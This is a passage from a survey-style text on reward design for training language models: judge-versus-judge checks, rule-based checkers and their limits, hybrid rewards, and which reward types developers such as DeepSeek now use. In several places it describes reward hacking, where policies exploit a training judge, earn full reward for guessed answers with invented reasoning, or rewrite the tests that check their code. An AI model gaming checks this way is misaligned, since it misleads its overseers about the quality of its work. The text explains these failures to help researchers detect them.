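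*Rubric Dropout* recommends a similar check for tasks without a rule-based test. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another model family grades the same answers as the training judge. A widening gap between their scores suggests that the policy is learning to exploit the training judge, while a constant gap may only mean that one judge is more lenient. Liu and colleagues' results show that this check can miss exploitation when the same strategy fools both judges.

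### What a program can check

A program that compares answers has no learned parameters, so it needs no preference labels and can't overfit them. It also gives the same result every time. Automatic checks can take very little time, as they did for *CantoneseLLM v2*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) exaggerates a little in describing such rewards as having "zero latency," since running a program's tests takes some time.

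The main limit of automatic checks is coverage. No simple program can test whether advice is kind or a story is good, and even in math, one answer can take many equivalent forms and a proof has no single correct text. A checker can also make mistakes when the policy changes the format of its answers. Wang's policies sometimes stopped using the marker that introduced the final answer. In a manual review of 300 answers that the checker had marked wrong and a judge had accepted, the checker was mistaken on 5.7%.

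A policy can exploit a checker too. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of reward hacking that a reward for the final answer is the same for a lucky guess with invented reasoning as for a valid solution. Policies that write code may be able to rewrite the tests. These failures resemble overoptimization of a reward model, except that the flaw lies in the rule or its environment instead of in learned scores.

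Programs can also limit the damage from a judge's errors. *AgentTune* (2026), which describes a system for training tool-using agents, caps the judge's score at 0.2 if an answer shares no words with the documents the agent retrieved. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes models that predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent. Their reward combines a judge's score on a five-part rubric with a program's check of part of the output, and the judge's biases cannot affect that check. An alternative reward, based on a judge's verdict on whether the output could have come from a real environment, barely worked because the judge rejected too many good predictions.

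### Which rewards developers use now

DeepSeek has dropped scalar reward models, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its report on models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. Rules and test cases supply the reward for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, the policy judges answers using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. DeepSeek says it made this change because scalar models need extensive human annotation, while a judge that can reason scores more robustly and needs only a small, varied set of human labels. The report gives no figures alongside these claims.

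Using one network as both policy and judge saves the memory a separate reward model would need, but the network still has to generate every judgment. Sharing a network may also make errors harder to detect. If the network has wrongly learned that hot water removes wine stains, it may recommend hot water and then approve its own recommendation. Wang and colleagues warn more generally in their survey that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other and develop the same blind spots.

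Other developers were still training separate scalar reward models in 2025, including NVIDIA for Nemotron-Cascade and Cohere for Command A. These reports are too few to establish what most developers do.

Smaller reward models are also still used as one part of a larger reward. Li and colleagues kept a 1B scalar model, with a weight of 0.1, to keep answers readable, because they were training directly from a pretrained model and couldn't rely on the usual KL penalty to preserve good writing. When they started from a chat model instead, they dropped the scalar model and used the KL penalty. *AgentTune* uses its language-model judge mainly for evaluation, on the grounds that calling it for every answer during training adds a long delay for little extra signal. For a learned reward during training, it offers a small text classifier, which is again a separately trained model that scores answers.
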